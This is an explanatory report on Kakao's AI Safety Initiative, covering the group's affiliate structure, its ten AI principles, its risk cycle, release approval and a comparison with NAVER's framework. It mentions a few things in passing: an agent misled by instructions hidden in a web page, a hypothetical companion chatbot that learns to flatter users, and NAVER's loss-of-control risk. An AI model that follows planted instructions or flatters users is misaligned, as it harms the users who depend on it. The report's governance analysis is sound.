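# Kakao's AI Safety Initiative and Group-Level Risk Management

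## What is Kakao, and which bodies oversee its AI?

Kakao is a South Korean internet company that runs KakaoTalk, the country's dominant messaging app, and heads a group of companies in banking, payments, taxis and entertainment. It announced the Kakao AI Safety Initiative (Kakao ASI) at its developer conference on 23 October 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Establishes AI Risk Management System Kakao ASI... Proactive Risk Identification*. The initiative is a framework for finding and reducing AI risks throughout a system's life, from design to later updates. Kakao lists its three parts as ethical principles, a repeating risk management cycle, and "AI risk governance", which roughly means who decides what.

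Outsiders can't easily tell which body decides what, because some of the bodies that deal with AI belong to Kakao itself and others to the wider group, a few have nearly identical names, and the same person heads both structures.

### From messenger to business group

Kim Beom-su founded Kakao's predecessor, IWILAB, in 2006 after leaving the internet company NHN. KakaoTalk came out in March 2010 and grew so quickly that the company renamed itself Kakao that September. In 2014 it merged with Daum, one of Korea's first web portals, and then moved into finance, transport and entertainment. In April 2016 the government designated Kakao a large business group, a status that brings extra disclosure duties. 정 (2026), in *카카오, 둘로 나눈다...김범수 "AI 시대 차원이 다른 민첩함 요구⋯구조 재설계" [종합]*, gives this history as background to a plan to split the company in two.

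Kakao (2025) reports 50 million KakaoTalk users in a country of about 52 million people. Chung Shin-a, the chief executive since March 2024, says 30 million people actively talk in its chat rooms. By either count, an AI feature inside KakaoTalk reaches a large part of the population, including many people who would never have looked for an AI product.

The group's other businesses are also well known in Korea. KakaoBank is a bank without branches, Kakao Pay handles payments, and Kakao Mobility runs a taxi-hailing app. Kakao Entertainment and the K-pop company SM Entertainment produce music and other content, and Kakao Piccoma sells digital comics. Games were a main business until 2026, when the Japanese company LINE Yahoo took control of Kakao Games. The group had record revenue of about 8.1 trillion won in 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Jungsin A's Second Term' Kakao Accelerates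 AI-Centered Business Restructuring (Comprehensive)*.

Kanana is Kakao's name for its own family of AI models and the services built on them. Most of the models are small. Kanana Nano runs on the user's phone, so "Kanana in KakaoTalk", the assistant that uses it, doesn't need to send conversations to a server. Kakao has also released small models from the Kanana-2 series as open source, so anyone can download and build on them. Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation* covers their safety tests.

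Much of the AI that Kakao's users encounter comes from other companies. "ChatGPT for Kakao" puts OpenAI's chatbot in KakaoTalk's Chats tab, and Kakao is connecting outside services as agents, programs that carry out tasks for the user such as placing an order. In August 2026 the company said it would focus on AI services rather than data centres and cloud computing (Nam, 2026, *Kakao to focus on AI-based services, not infrastructure*). It wants more than 20 million people to use its AI every day by 2030. Testing Kanana models therefore covers only part of Kakao's AI risk. Someone also has to assess how other companies' models and agents behave inside KakaoTalk.

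### How many companies are in the group?

Here, an affiliate is a legally separate company in the Kakao group with its own board and chief executive. The Fair Trade Commission, Korea's competition regulator, keeps the official count. *카카오, 계열사 147개→92개…다이어트 끝내고 AI 성장 모드 돌입* (변, 2026) lists the regulator's figures by year, and Kakao's own numbers fit well between them.

| Date | Affiliates | Source |
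|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | 71 | Regulator, in 변 |
| May 2020 | 97 | Regulator, in 변 |
| May 2021 | 118 | Regulator, in 변 |
| May 2022 | 136 | Regulator, in 변 |
| May 2023 | 147 | Regulator, in 변 |
| September 2023 | 142 | Kakao |
| March 2024 | 132 | Kakao |
| May 2024 | 128 | Regulator, in 변 |
| May 2025 | 115 | Regulator, in 변 |
| October 2025 | 99 | Kakao |
| End of 2025 | 94 | Asia Business Daily |
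| May 2026 | 93 | Regulator, in 변 |
| August 2026 | 92 | Regulator, in 변 |

The number of companies in the group doubled in four years, then fell by more than a third in three. In October 2025 Chung told shareholders that the group would have around 80 companies by the end of the year, but it had 94.

The August figure of 92 is the latest full count, but it is already too high. It still included six Kakao Games companies. *대기업 계열사 재편…AI·디지털 금융 키우고 유사 법인 정리* (양, 2026) reports, from the regulator's next update, that eight companies left the Kakao group in the three months to 2 November, more than left any other group except SK. The article gives no new total and mentions no additions, so the present number is probably in the mid-80s.

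Other published counts of Kakao's companies measure different things. *'인적분할' 카카오, 125개 계열사 어디로···김범수의 '새판짜기' 시나리오는?* (유, 2026) cites the company's half-year report for a count of 125 consolidated subsidiaries at the end of June 2026, down from 146 six months earlier. These are the companies whose results Kakao must add to its own accounts under accounting rules. Kakao Games had left that list by June, but the regulator still counted its companies in August. *Kakao spin-off plan faces lingering investor distrust* (Nam, 2026) gives 158 affiliates for June 2021, forty more than the regulator had counted a month earlier. The larger number probably includes companies abroad.

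Korean critics call Kakao's expansion "octopus-style management". Politicians accused the company of moving into trades that small merchants relied on for their living, and investors disliked its habit of splitting off promising businesses and listing their shares separately. It did this with Kakao Games in 2020 and with KakaoBank and Kakao Pay in 2021.

### Why a group like this is hard to oversee

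Those listings matter for AI oversight because a listed affiliate has its own shareholders. If KakaoBank wanted to launch a chatbot that Kakao's safety staff thought wasn't ready, Kakao could not simply order the bank to stop. The bank's directors owe their duties to the bank, and investors who own shares in KakaoBank but not in Kakao could fairly question why the bank was taking instructions from Kakao.

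Kakao can influence its affiliates in three ways. It can vote its shares when an affiliate elects directors. It can have its own people on the affiliate's board, where they can argue and vote but may not have a majority. It can also ask the affiliate to sign an agreement, which binds only the companies that sign. None of these gives Kakao the authority a chief executive has over a department, and voting out a board to hold back a software update would be very slow.

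The regulators differ as well. Financial companies answer to financial authorities, who expect the responsible people to be inside the company they supervise. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, says that certain Korean financial companies must run their own committees for risk management, internal control and audit, and that these committees may handle the risks of AI models. Since 2024, such companies have also had to divide responsibility for risk among named executives, with the board's approval. At a bank, someone may therefore already be legally responsible for AI risk before any group committee reviews it. A group committee can add a second opinion, but it cannot take over that responsibility.

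Kakao long let its affiliates run themselves, a practice the Korean press called "autonomous management". In January 2024, Asia Business Daily's *In the End, Kim Beom-su Steps In Personally* reported that this practice was ending and that the founder was taking joint charge of the group's "control tower", the usual Korean term for a central body that sets policy and coordinates responses. The article judged the group's earlier control tower ineffective.

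### The bodies, and how far each one reaches

Enterprise risk management means tracking all of a company's risks, whether financial, legal, technical or reputational, in one process rather than separately in each department. Compliance means obeying the law and the company's internal rules. The term also covers the staff and procedures that check whether people follow them. Compliance only partly overlaps with AI safety, since a chatbot's advice can be legal and still dangerous. A guardrail model is a separate AI model that checks users' messages and the main model's answers, and flags or blocks unsafe content.

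Three bodies cover Kakao alone:

- The AI Safety team, which Kakao created in April 2024, runs Kakao ASI and assesses the company's own AI models and services.
- The Enterprise Risk Management Committee (ERM Committee) sits under the chief executive and reviews risks of every kind across the company, AI among them.
- The board's ESG Committee (the letters stand for environmental, social and governance) is a committee of Kakao's own directors, so its formal authority ends with Kakao.

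Three others work at the level of the group:

- The Corporate Alignment Council (CA Council) coordinates the companies of the group, and Kakao calls it the "highest consultative body" for doing so.
- The Group Tech Ethics Subcommittee has dealt with AI and technology ethics across the group since April 2024.
- The Compliance and Trust Committee, which has mostly outside members and dates from late 2023, monitors legal compliance at Kakao and at those affiliates that signed up to it.

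The CA Council is a consultative body. Kakao describes its role as building consensus and coordinating interests, and assigns it seven fields, which are finance, investment, personnel, ESG, public relations, public affairs and compliance, but not AI. The council has made some firm rules. Kakao (2024) announced that affiliates must go through a risk review before they decide on new investments, fundraising or share sales, but this requirement does not cover new AI services.

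The Group Tech Ethics Subcommittee is the group-level body most closely involved in overseeing Kakao's AI. It replaced a "Community Technology Ethics Committee", which had inspected technology ethics affiliate by affiliate. Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Publishes '2024 Group Technology Ethics Report'... Enhancing Safety and Transparency* describes its task as checking for risks in advance and managing the group's policies as a whole. Kakao also calls it the "Group Tech Ethics Committee" on its sustainability pages, and by July 2026 was using the name "AI and Technology Ethics Subcommittee".

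More confusingly, Kakao has had two ESG committees. One belongs to the board, and the other belonged to the CA Council. Asia Business Daily's *Kakao CA Council Forms 5 Committees...Strengthening Affiliate Control* reported in 2024 that Kwon Dae-yeol would chair the council's committee and that it would work with the Compliance and Trust Committee. Kakao's *Reforming the CA Consultative Body Structure* (2026) explains that on 1 February 2026 the council replaced its committees and divisions with three offices (investment, finance and personnel) and four "supervisors". Kwon became the supervisor for ESG, and the council's ESG and compliance staff moved to Kakao's headquarters.

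That move blurs the line between the company and the group, which was never clear at the top. Chung is both chief executive of Kakao and chair of the CA Council, according to Kakao's list of directors. The ERM Committee sits under Chung as chief executive, and Chung also leads the council, which coordinates the affiliates. Holding both posts may help information travel between the two bodies, but it also means the council cannot independently check Kakao's chief executive.

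### A split in January 2027

Kakao's structure may change. On 21 August 2026 its board approved a plan to split the company into KakaoAI, which would take KakaoTalk, advertising, shopping and the AI business, and KakaoX, which would hold the stakes in the bank, the payments company, Kakao Mobility and the entertainment companies. Shareholders vote on 17 December 2026, and if they approve the plan, the split takes effect on 1 January 2027.

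The executives gave their reasons at a press conference reported by 정 (2026), in *[일문일답] 카카오 "인적분할, 주주가치 제고 위한 결정⋯카카오X, 지주사 전환 계획 無*. Chung, who would lead KakaoAI, said that the new company would stop managing affiliates and focus entirely on its core business. It would keep developing its own models because Kakao needs cheap ones that understand the context of its users' conversations. Kim Do-young, who would lead KakaoX, said that the two companies would run independently but that cooperation within the group would not change.

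This division is awkward for AI oversight. Most headquarters staff, presumably including the AI Safety team, would go to KakaoAI, while KakaoX would keep the shares that give Kakao its influence over the affiliates. The people who know how to assess a model would then work for a different company from the people who can vote on an affiliate's directors. Neither executive explained at the press conference where the group committees would belong.

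### Did the crises cause the centralisation?

Kakao built most of this oversight structure in under a year. The Compliance and Trust Committee presented its first members in November 2023, the CA Council took its new form in January 2024, the AI Safety team and the Group Tech Ethics Subcommittee followed in April, and Kakao ASI came in October. Kakao had just been through several crises, including a long KakaoTalk outage in 2022 and a criminal investigation into share trading in 2023. These crises seem to have led to the new oversight, and the founder came close to saying so when he met the chair of the new compliance committee. According to Kakao's account of the meeting, he said that the company had put speed first and that "we lacked a fully systematized approach".

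The timing of the reforms alone doesn't show whether Kakao made them to win back public trust. Kakao already had a technology ethics committee and a control tower, so some centralising was under way before the reforms. It was also preparing to offer AI to nearly every Korean with a phone, which would have been a reason to set up an AI safety team even at a company with a spotless record. Kakao says it cut its affiliates both to focus on AI and to win back public trust.

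The earlier crises may explain why Kakao centralised its management of the group in general without explaining its oversight of AI. An outage and a share-trading case are good reasons to watch affiliates more closely, but neither is obviously a reason to test a language model before release. Showing that the crises also shaped the AI bodies would require more specific evidence than the order of events, such as a statement from the time that connects the two, or a rule in Kakao ASI that addresses something that had gone wrong.

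## What does the AI Safety Initiative require?

Kakao ASI mostly requires staff to follow a procedure in which they identify, assess and address risks and get approval. Kakao has published little about what result would be good enough. The fullest account is in the group's annual technology ethics report, *2024 카카오 그룹 기술윤리 보고서* (2024). The framework has three parts: ethical principles, which are the basis for decisions; a risk management cycle, which sets out how staff handle risks; and AI risk governance, the chain of approval from the AI Safety team through the ERM Committee to top management.

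### Ten principles on three levels

Kakao based the framework on its existing "Kakao Group Guidelines for Responsible AI", which date from March 2023. In late 2024 it revised the guidelines, adding a tenth principle and sorting all ten into a universal principle, an upper level and a middle level.

| Level | Principle | What Kakao undertakes |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | 1. Social ethics | Keep all AI work within society's ethics and aim for human benefit and happiness |
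| Upper | 2. Inclusiveness | Let everyone use the group's AI equally, whatever their age or disability |
| Upper | 3. Human rights | Respect human rights throughout, and prepare to prevent and respond to violations |
| Middle | 4. Non-discrimination | Guard against bias by sex, race, origin or religion |
| Middle | 5. Transparency | Keep telling users what the AI is for and what its risks are |
| Middle | 6. Security, safety and independence | Defend systems against attack and tampering, and plan for malfunctions |
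| Middle | 7. Privacy | Protect users' privacy during development and use |
| Middle | 8. User protection | Build in the protections that the law demands, and keep checking that they work |
| Middle | 9. Guarding against side effects | Accept that AI is imperfect and prepare for social effects that nobody intended |
| Middle | 10. User autonomy | Try to prevent harmful overdependence on AI |

Kakao says the levels make the role of each principle clearer. It does not say that a higher principle overrides a lower one, and some likely conflicts are between principles on the same level. For example, protecting privacy usually means storing as little of a conversation as possible, but noticing that a user has become dangerously attached to a chatbot may require storing more of it. Privacy and user autonomy are both on the middle level, so staff would have to use their judgement to settle that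 conflict.

Most of the ten requirements are promises to try, so they are hard to break. Under the transparency requirement, Kakao will explain its AI only as far as it can without harming its competitiveness.

### From the 2018 charter to user autonomy

Kakao had already limited explanations in the same way before the guidelines, in its January 2018 "Algorithm Ethics" charter, which it describes as the first by a Korean company. The current version, in Kakao's *AI Ethics*, has eight clauses. The original five cover social ethics, bias, training data, manipulation and explanation. Kakao added clauses on inclusiveness in August 2019, on children and young people in July 2020, and on privacy in May 2022.

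The 2023 guidelines kept most of this but dropped the separate clause on children. None of the ten principles is specifically about children, and the inclusiveness principle mentions age only as part of a promise of equal access. In 2025 the Group Tech Ethics Subcommittee wrote a separate checklist for protecting children and teenagers, drawing on a UNICEF method for assessing how digital services affect children's rights, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Publishes '2025 Technology Ethics Report'... Develops Youth Protection Checklist* (2025). Parts of the group also still use the old charter. Kakao Mobility adopted it, along with the guidelines, as its own principles in 2024.

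In the tenth principle, "User Agency" (Kakao, 2024), Kakao promises to try to prevent people from depending on AI so heavily that they lose their autonomy or endanger their physical, mental or social safety. Kakao settled the principle's wording with the Korean Society of AI Ethics. Elsewhere, the company has translated the principle's Korean name as "user autonomy" and "user subjectivity". Kakao's technology ethics report dates the addition to October 2024 in one place and November in another, so Kakao may have added the principle slightly after introducing the framework.

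Kakao says it made the change because flaws in the technology and users' overreliance were interacting, in some cases to the point of threatening human life. Byeon Sun-yong, a professor of ethics education who helped Kakao with the clause, called it a response to overdependence on and obsession with AI services.

This principle conflicts with Kakao's commercial interest more directly than the other nine. Heavy use helps Kakao reach its target for daily AI users and overdependence harms users, but the principle includes nothing to help staff distinguish the two.

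### Identify, assess, respond

In the risk management cycle, staff identify risks, assess them in order to rank them, respond to them, and then start again. Kakao applies the cycle during design, development, testing, deployment, monitoring and updates, so a single check before launch is not enough.

Kakao's English guide, *AI ethical principles and AI risk management framework*, also divides risks by cause into technical risks, which the AI creates, and ethical risks, which people create. The word "ethical" is a little misleading, because the person need not mean any harm. When Kakao announced the framework, Asia Business Daily reported that it also covers risks from negligence or mistakes. A user who tricks a chatbot into writing abuse creates an ethical risk, and so, presumably, does an engineer who forgets to switch on a filter.

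The division is meant to fit the assessment to the kind of risk. This makes sense up to a point, since engineers can often measure and correct a fault in a model, while misuse may call for rules, monitoring or a different product. But many risks have both technical and human causes. Kakao (2025) describes a talk by Lee Sang-ho, then its head of AI quality and safety, about three risks inherent in language models. They lose information and so make things up, they can reproduce harmful material from their training, and their conversational interface makes misuse easy. The last risk depends on both a person's actions and the model's design. Bias is just as hard to classify, since people choose the training data and the model reproduces the biases in it.

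Kakao has published the ten principles in full, along with the names and order of the steps, the division of risks by cause and an outline of the approval chain. Neither the 2024 report nor the English guide contains a list of risks staff must consider, a scale for rating them, a set of required tests or a level at which a risk becomes unacceptable. Kakao also presented the framework at its 2024 developer conference and in its online magazine. Its staff may well use internal scales, but without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether Kakao applies the framework strictly or leniently.

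### An illustration: a companion chatbot in a messenger

Suppose Kakao planned a companion chatbot for KakaoTalk, a character with a name and a memory that chats with lonely people in the evening. The product and all the numbers that follow are imaginary.

The AI Safety team would start identifying risks while the chatbot was still being designed. Some risks would come from the AI, which might invent medical facts or respond warmly when a user describes a plan for suicide. Others would come from people, such as users who coax the character into sexual conversation or a developer who forgets to turn the age check back on after a test.

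Dependence is harder to classify. A user might gradually stop seeing friends because the chatbot is easier company. The user chose to keep talking, but the designers gave the character its affectionate good-night messages, and the model may have learned to flatter. Staff may add a warning for users if they treat this as a human-caused risk, or retrain the model if they treat it as an AI-caused one. Kakao's reason for the tenth principle was that both causes act together, but it has no category for risks that combine them. It also hasn't published a list that would require the team to consider dependence, though the tenth principle should prompt them to.

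Next, the team would assess each risk. Suppose that in testing the chatbot gives an unsafe answer in 2 of every 1,000 conversations about self-harm. If a million people use it and 1% of them raise the subject once a month, it would give about 20 unsafe answers a month in 10,000 such conversations. In a trial with 1,000 users, it would give about one every four years. The failure rate is the same in both cases, so a useful scale would also have to account for the number of users. Kakao's public descriptions include neither a scale nor a test for dependence, which develops over weeks and would not show up in a test that scores single answers.

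Kakao reports that KakaoBank rates each AI model as high, medium or low risk. Teams must complete a set of checks for high-risk and medium-risk models, but the checks are voluntary for low-risk models. High-risk models also need approval from the bank's chief AI governance officer. Kakao has published no such grades for Kakao ASI, although it described both systems in the same report.

To respond, the team could put a guardrail model such as Kanana Safeguard between the chatbot and its users. It could direct people in danger to a crisis line, limit the service to adults or remove the chatbot's memory. It could also advise against launching. If the changes cut unsafe answers from 20 a month to 5, someone would still have to decide whether 5 is acceptable, and Kakao has given no threshold.

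The cycle would repeat after launch. For example, an update might make the character more affectionate, and the time teenagers spend with it each evening might rise from 20 minutes to 90. The framework covers both monitoring and updates, so the team should restart the cycle and look for new risks. However, no published threshold or timetable would require it to. A slow rise without an update would be even easier to miss.

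### What has changed for AI agents?

If the companion could also send messages and buy gifts, a misunderstanding that used to produce a silly reply could result in a payment. The cause could be the model, a vague request, an outside shop's software, or instructions that a stranger had hidden in a web page. Classifying these failures as AI-caused or human-caused would not determine which company had to fix them.

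Kakao began building this kind of service after announcing Kakao ASI. In September 2025, it presented PlayMCP and PlayTools, which connect AI models to services such as KakaoTalk, the music service Melon and KakaoBank. In one of Kakao's examples, a user asks ChatGPT inside KakaoTalk to message their parents, and the AI sends the message using a KakaoTalk tool. The tools come from partners that have agreements with Kakao, so the company could set safety conditions by contract. Lee described the AI Safety Initiative on the day of the presentation but mentioned no changes to it for agents. He announced that Kakao was extending its guardrails to cover images and video.

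Asia Business Daily's coverage of the group's 2025 technology ethics report mentions the children's checklist and new staff training, but no revision of the framework. In August 2026, the newspaper reported that Kakao planned to routinely assess the safety of all the in-house models it offers to the public before releasing them, and to extend its evaluations to the risks of agents. Kakao was already connecting agents to its services while it was still planning to evaluate their safety. The plan for routine assessments also doesn't cover agents that run on other companies' models.

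### Triggers and stopping rules at NAVER

Many AI developers build their frameworks around dangerous capabilities that require strong safeguards, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. They test models for these capabilities and commit to adding protection or stopping when a model reaches a certain level.

Kakao's Korean rival NAVER has a partly similar framework. NAVER (2024) focuses on loss of control, which it defines as AI severely disempowering the human species, and on misuse, such as developing biochemical weapons. NAVER reassesses its most capable "frontier" systems every three months, or sooner if a system's performance grows sixfold. The amount of computing used to train a system can serve as a measure of its performance.

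To assess the risk of misuse, NAVER's staff ask whether a system has a general or special purpose and whether it has a low or high need for safety guardrails. They may release a general-purpose system with a low need and then monitor it, but they must hold back one with a high need until they have taken more safety measures. A special-purpose system with a low need goes only to authorised users, and one with a high need stays unreleased.

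Kakao ASI has no published equivalent of either rule. The cycle repeats at every stage of a system's life, but Kakao does not specify a time interval or performance increase that would trigger a new assessment. Top management gives final approval after the risk assessment and can presumably refuse it, but Kakao does not say when they would have to.

| | Kakao ASI | KakaoBank | NAVER |
|---|---|---|---|
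| Main risks | Any risk from AI or people | Risks of the bank's own AI models | Loss of control and misuse |
| Published grades | None | High, medium, low | Four combinations of purpose and need for guardrails |
| When staff look again | Throughout the life of a system, with no set interval | Regular performance checks, for example monthly or quarterly | Every three months for frontier systems, or after a sixfold rise in performance |
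| Published limits on release | Top management must approve | The chief AI governance officer must approve high-risk models | No release while the need for guardrails is high |

NAVER does not define a high need for guardrails or specify what finding would show that it was losing control of a system. Training computation is also a weak measure of performance, because better methods can improve a model without more computation. It is also unclear whether the ban on special-purpose systems is permanent. NAVER says in its announcement that it withholds any system with a high need for safety measures until it has reduced the risks enough, which suggests that it could eventually release such a system.

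If NAVER's staff rated the hypothetical companion chatbot's need for guardrails as high, they would have to hold back its release, which Kakao's published rules would not require. But NAVER's staff might never give it that rating, because a lonely person's attachment to a chatbot is neither loss of control nor misuse as NAVER defines them. Kakao's tenth principle does mention this kind of attachment.

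### Which Seoul pledges did Kakao sign?

Companies made two separate sets of promises around the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Kakao joined only the less demanding one, so it did not have the reason NAVER had to publish thresholds.

Kakao says it is one of 14 companies behind the Seoul AI Business Pledge. The telecoms company KT, which also signed, describes the pledge as a voluntary promise about the direction companies should take on responsibility, progress and the benefits of AI.

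The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are much more specific. Their signatories promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and to explain how they chose them. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also had to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy from that September, lists 16 signatories, including NAVER and Samsung Electronics but not Kakao. NAVER published its framework within four weeks of the commitments.

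Of the 14 businesses behind the Seoul AI Business Pledge, eight also signed the frontier commitments. The other six were Kakao, KT, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Adobe and Salesforce. The commitments apply only to general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced models, so a company without such a model would have had little to commit to. Kakao's absence is therefore weak evidence about how seriously it takes safety, but it does mean that Kakao never made this public promise to set thresholds.

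### Does a service company need a different framework?

Kakao has a good reason not to copy NAVER's scale, which has no regular evaluation for systems below the frontier. Kakao's open Kanana-2 models of July 2026 are very small by current standards, with about 1.3 billion and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Under NAVER's scale, Kakao's own models would have no scheduled assessment.

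Kakao's risks depend heavily on how many people use its services and what they use them for. In the chatbot example, a modest failure rate across a million users led to 20 unsafe answers a month, without any dangerous new ability. A framework that covers only help with weapons would miss those answers, as well as a chatbot that misunderstands Korean slang for self-harm.

It also makes sense for Kakao and OpenAI to divide the safety work. OpenAI signed the frontier commitments and is better placed than Kakao to test whether its models could help someone build a weapon. Kakao knows more about who uses KakaoTalk, how old they are and how they talk to each other. It should examine what happens when it offers OpenAI's model to those people, even if it relies on OpenAI for the rest.

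All of this supports a different choice of risks, but it does not explain why Kakao has published no grades, triggers or stopping rules. KakaoBank also serves ordinary customers, and it has grades. Kakao could set a maximum rate of unsafe answers to teenagers, or require a new assessment whenever a chatbot gains a memory or the ability to spend money. One objection is that fixed numbers can make staff complacent about cases just below the limit, and that dependence is difficult to measure. Kakao could address much of this objection by using the numbers to trigger a review, while still allowing managers to stop a product that had passed.

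A service framework is hardest to justify for the models that Kakao releases openly. Anyone who downloads an open Kanana model can retrain it and run it without Kakao's guardrail. Kakao can't monitor conversations with these copies or make people install a safer version later. Later rounds of the risk cycle can therefore do little for such a model, and its safety depends almost entirely on the assessment before release and the people who approve the release.

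## Who decides whether an AI model is released?

Kakao's top management gives final approval for release. Under Kakao ASI, the AI Safety team first assesses the model, and the ERM Committee reviews that assessment. This gives several groups a chance to notice a problem, but they are not independent, because all three work under the same chief executive, Chung Shin-a. Kakao has not published rules on when a difficult case goes to the next level or who can block a release.

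### From a review request to a release

The AI Safety team, led by Kim Kyung-hoon, does most of the detailed work. In its 2024 technology ethics report, Kakao describes two task forces inside the team. The AI Guardrail task force develops Kakao's guardrail model and adapts it to each new service. The AI Guardians task force reviews services and models, and brings in staff from the legal, security, privacy, external affairs and public relations departments. It replaced an AI policy task force that Kakao had set up in April 2023.

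An AI Guardians review has four steps. The people building a service ask for a review, and the task force sends them comments and the results of a safety evaluation. The builders then make improvements, and the task force gives a final opinion.

For the imaginary companion chatbot, the legal staff might ask whether Kakao would be liable for its medical remarks. Security staff would want to know whether a stranger could extract what the character remembers about a user, and public relations staff would consider how a leaked conversation would look in a newspaper. Reviewing the product together helps because their advice can conflict. For example, the lawyers might want the chatbot to refuse any conversation about suicide, while the safety staff worry that a refusal would leave someone in danger with nobody to talk to.

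However, the task force only gives an opinion. Kakao doesn't explain what happens if the builders reject the comments, or if the lawyers are satisfied but the privacy staff are not.

The later levels are just as loosely defined:

| Level | What Kakao assigns to it | What Kakao leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety team | Runs the risk cycle, shares the results and keeps the framework up to date | Whether it can refuse to pass a model on |
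| ERM Committee | Reviews and agrees on the assessment, and decides which matters need a decision from management | Whether a release can go ahead without its agreement |
| Top management | Gives final approval to release models that have completed the assessment | Which executives decide, and when they must refuse |

The duties of the committee and management aren't fully consistent. If management approves every model, it isn't obvious why the committee has to pick out matters for management to decide. If management sees only the cases the committee picks out, someone else must approve the remaining models, and Kakao doesn't say who.

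Management most likely signs off on every release, and the committee separately escalates harder questions, such as whether to accept a risk that staff can't remove. The group's Core checklist supports this reading. Kakao is one of the ten companies in the scheme, and each company's chief executive must sign the checklist before the company launches or updates an AI service. But a chief executive who signs for every update can't study each one closely, so the people who choose what to bring to Chung's attention may have more influence over a release than the signature suggests.

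It is also unclear whether the ERM Committee has a veto. Kakao describes the committee's role with the Korean word *hapui*, which means reaching an agreement. This suggests the committee could hold up a release by withholding its consent. But the committee works under the chief executive, who could presumably overrule it.

It also isn't clear whether a new service built on another company's model would need management's final approval, because Kakao describes that approval as covering models. "ChatGPT for Kakao", which runs on OpenAI's model, should at least have received an opinion from the AI Guardians, who review services as well as models.

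### How the ERM Committee handles a risk

The ERM Committee dates from December 2022, almost two years before Kakao ASI, so Kakao connected its AI framework to a process it had designed for risks in general. Kakao (2025) explains that process in its ESG report for 2024.

Senior leaders from each department form an ERM Support Division. Every week they look for risks in their own areas and grade them by scale and frequency. Scale covers possible losses and the effects on Kakao's strategy and reputation. Frequency covers how often something has happened and how likely it is to happen in future. The division also decides who will be responsible for each risk.

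The leaders report risks to the ERM Committee "as needed". The committee sets the level of control based on the potential losses and how likely the risk is to affect the company's value. The division then checks on the response every week until the risk is resolved. Urgent matters can be reviewed immediately through a separate reporting route.

Kakao sorts its risks into 13 non-financial categories and one financial category, which covers exchange rates, interest rates, capital, credit and tax. The non-financial categories include technology ethics, privacy, user protection, information security, compliance, reputation, human rights, climate change and scandals involving Kakao's own staff.

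The companion chatbot would fit at least five of these categories. Its bad advice would come under technology ethics and user protection, its memory under privacy, its treatment of vulnerable people under human rights, and the newspaper stories under reputation. Several department leaders could therefore report the problem, which is an advantage, but each might see only part of it and give it a modest grade.

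A bigger weakness of the grading is that every published measure of scale concerns damage to Kakao. Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous advice to a few isolated people who never complain. In the same month it insults a celebrity, and the screenshot spreads across the country. The advice is much worse for users, but the insult could easily get the higher grade because it does more harm to Kakao's reputation. Similarly, when Kakao describes the AI risks it may face in future, it warns that biased or hateful AI could damage trust in the company, its competitiveness and its reputation, but does not discuss how such AI would affect the people subjected to it.

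A committee that has to compare a chatbot with a tax dispute needs a common measure, and damage to the company is an obvious one. The user protection and human rights categories also define risk partly by what happens to people. The AI Safety team can presumably examine harm to users in much more detail, but the ERM Committee would miss much of that detail if it received only a grade instead of the team's full assessment.

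Frequency is hard to grade for a new product. If, even with the safety team's changes, the chatbot would give 5 unsafe answers a month, or 60 a year, the count on launch day would still be zero. Staff would have to rely on an estimate, which again comes from the AI Safety team's tests.

Kakao's risk chapter doesn't name the members of the ERM Committee, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them has the technical knowledge to challenge those tests.

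Kakao's accounts of how often the committee meets also conflict. In the technology ethics report of December 2024, Kakao says the committee holds its regular meeting on the last Thursday of each month. In the ESG report, published seven months later and mostly about the same year, it says the committee meets weekly. Kakao may have changed the schedule in between. It may also have confused the committee with the Support Division in one of the reports, although the ESG report describes weekly work by both.

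If the committee meets monthly, a model that just misses a meeting could wait up to five weeks, and its developers would have a strong reason to try to bypass the committee. If it meets weekly, the wait would be short enough for the committee to review every model.

A dispute over KakaoTalk raises doubts about how well the process restrains product managers. In September 2025 Kakao redesigned the app's Friends tab as a social-network-style feed. Users objected so strongly that the company backed down in just over a week, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Ends CPO Structure... Shifts to 'User-Centered' Approach Through Reorganization* (2026). Hong Min-taek, the chief product officer, faced criticism for pushing the update through and resigned in May 2026.

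The redesign was an obvious risk to Kakao's reputation, which is one of the ERM categories, even though it was not a release of an AI model. Either the ERM Committee reviewed the redesign and failed to prevent a very predictable backlash, or a major change to an app that nearly every Korean uses bypassed the company's main risk process.

### What has the board done on AI?

Kakao's directors oversee this system but do not approve releases. The ERM Committee reports important matters to the board's ESG Committee, its Audit Committee or the full board. The ESG Committee is responsible for non-financial risks, including technology ethics, so serious AI risks should normally go to it. It meets four times a year, which would be too infrequent for approving individual models.

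Kakao reports only one ESG Committee activity on Kakao ASI in 2024, a training session in December. Directors need to understand the framework to question how managers use it. But the session took place about two months after Kakao announced the framework, so it is not evidence that the directors helped shape it or examined any particular model. The ERM Committee reported on its year's work to the full board in 2024, and that report may have covered AI.

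Kakao gives more detail about the same committee's work on climate. It says the committee heard a report on 10 October 2024 about Kakao's internal carbon price, a notional cost that the company adds to its emissions when it compares investments. Kakao also published a five-step procedure for using the price. Its risk chapter contains nothing comparable on AI.

Choi Se-jung, who chaired the ESG Committee, wrote one of the two letters that open the ESG report. Choi discussed phishing, accessibility, small businesses and the climate, but not AI. Chung described the AI Safety team and Kakao ASI in the chief executive's letter.

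Kakao's reports also rank AI lower than one might expect. The 2024 ESG report treats user protection, privacy and information security, and climate change as "material" issues, and places technology and AI ethics among the "general" ones. According to Lee (2026), in *Kakao Publishes Sustainability Report*, the next year's report again analysed three major issues: user protection, information security and climate change. The directors may still consider AI, since harm from a chatbot could count as a user protection issue, but the ranking makes AI easier to overlook.

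Kakao has since given the subject more prominence, putting "Trust & Safety", meaning the transparent, accountable and safe development of AI, first among ten priorities on its new sustainability website. Kakao also says there that the ESG Committee "reviews and approves material issues and non-financial risks", which gives the committee a clear basis for asking to see the assessment of an important model.

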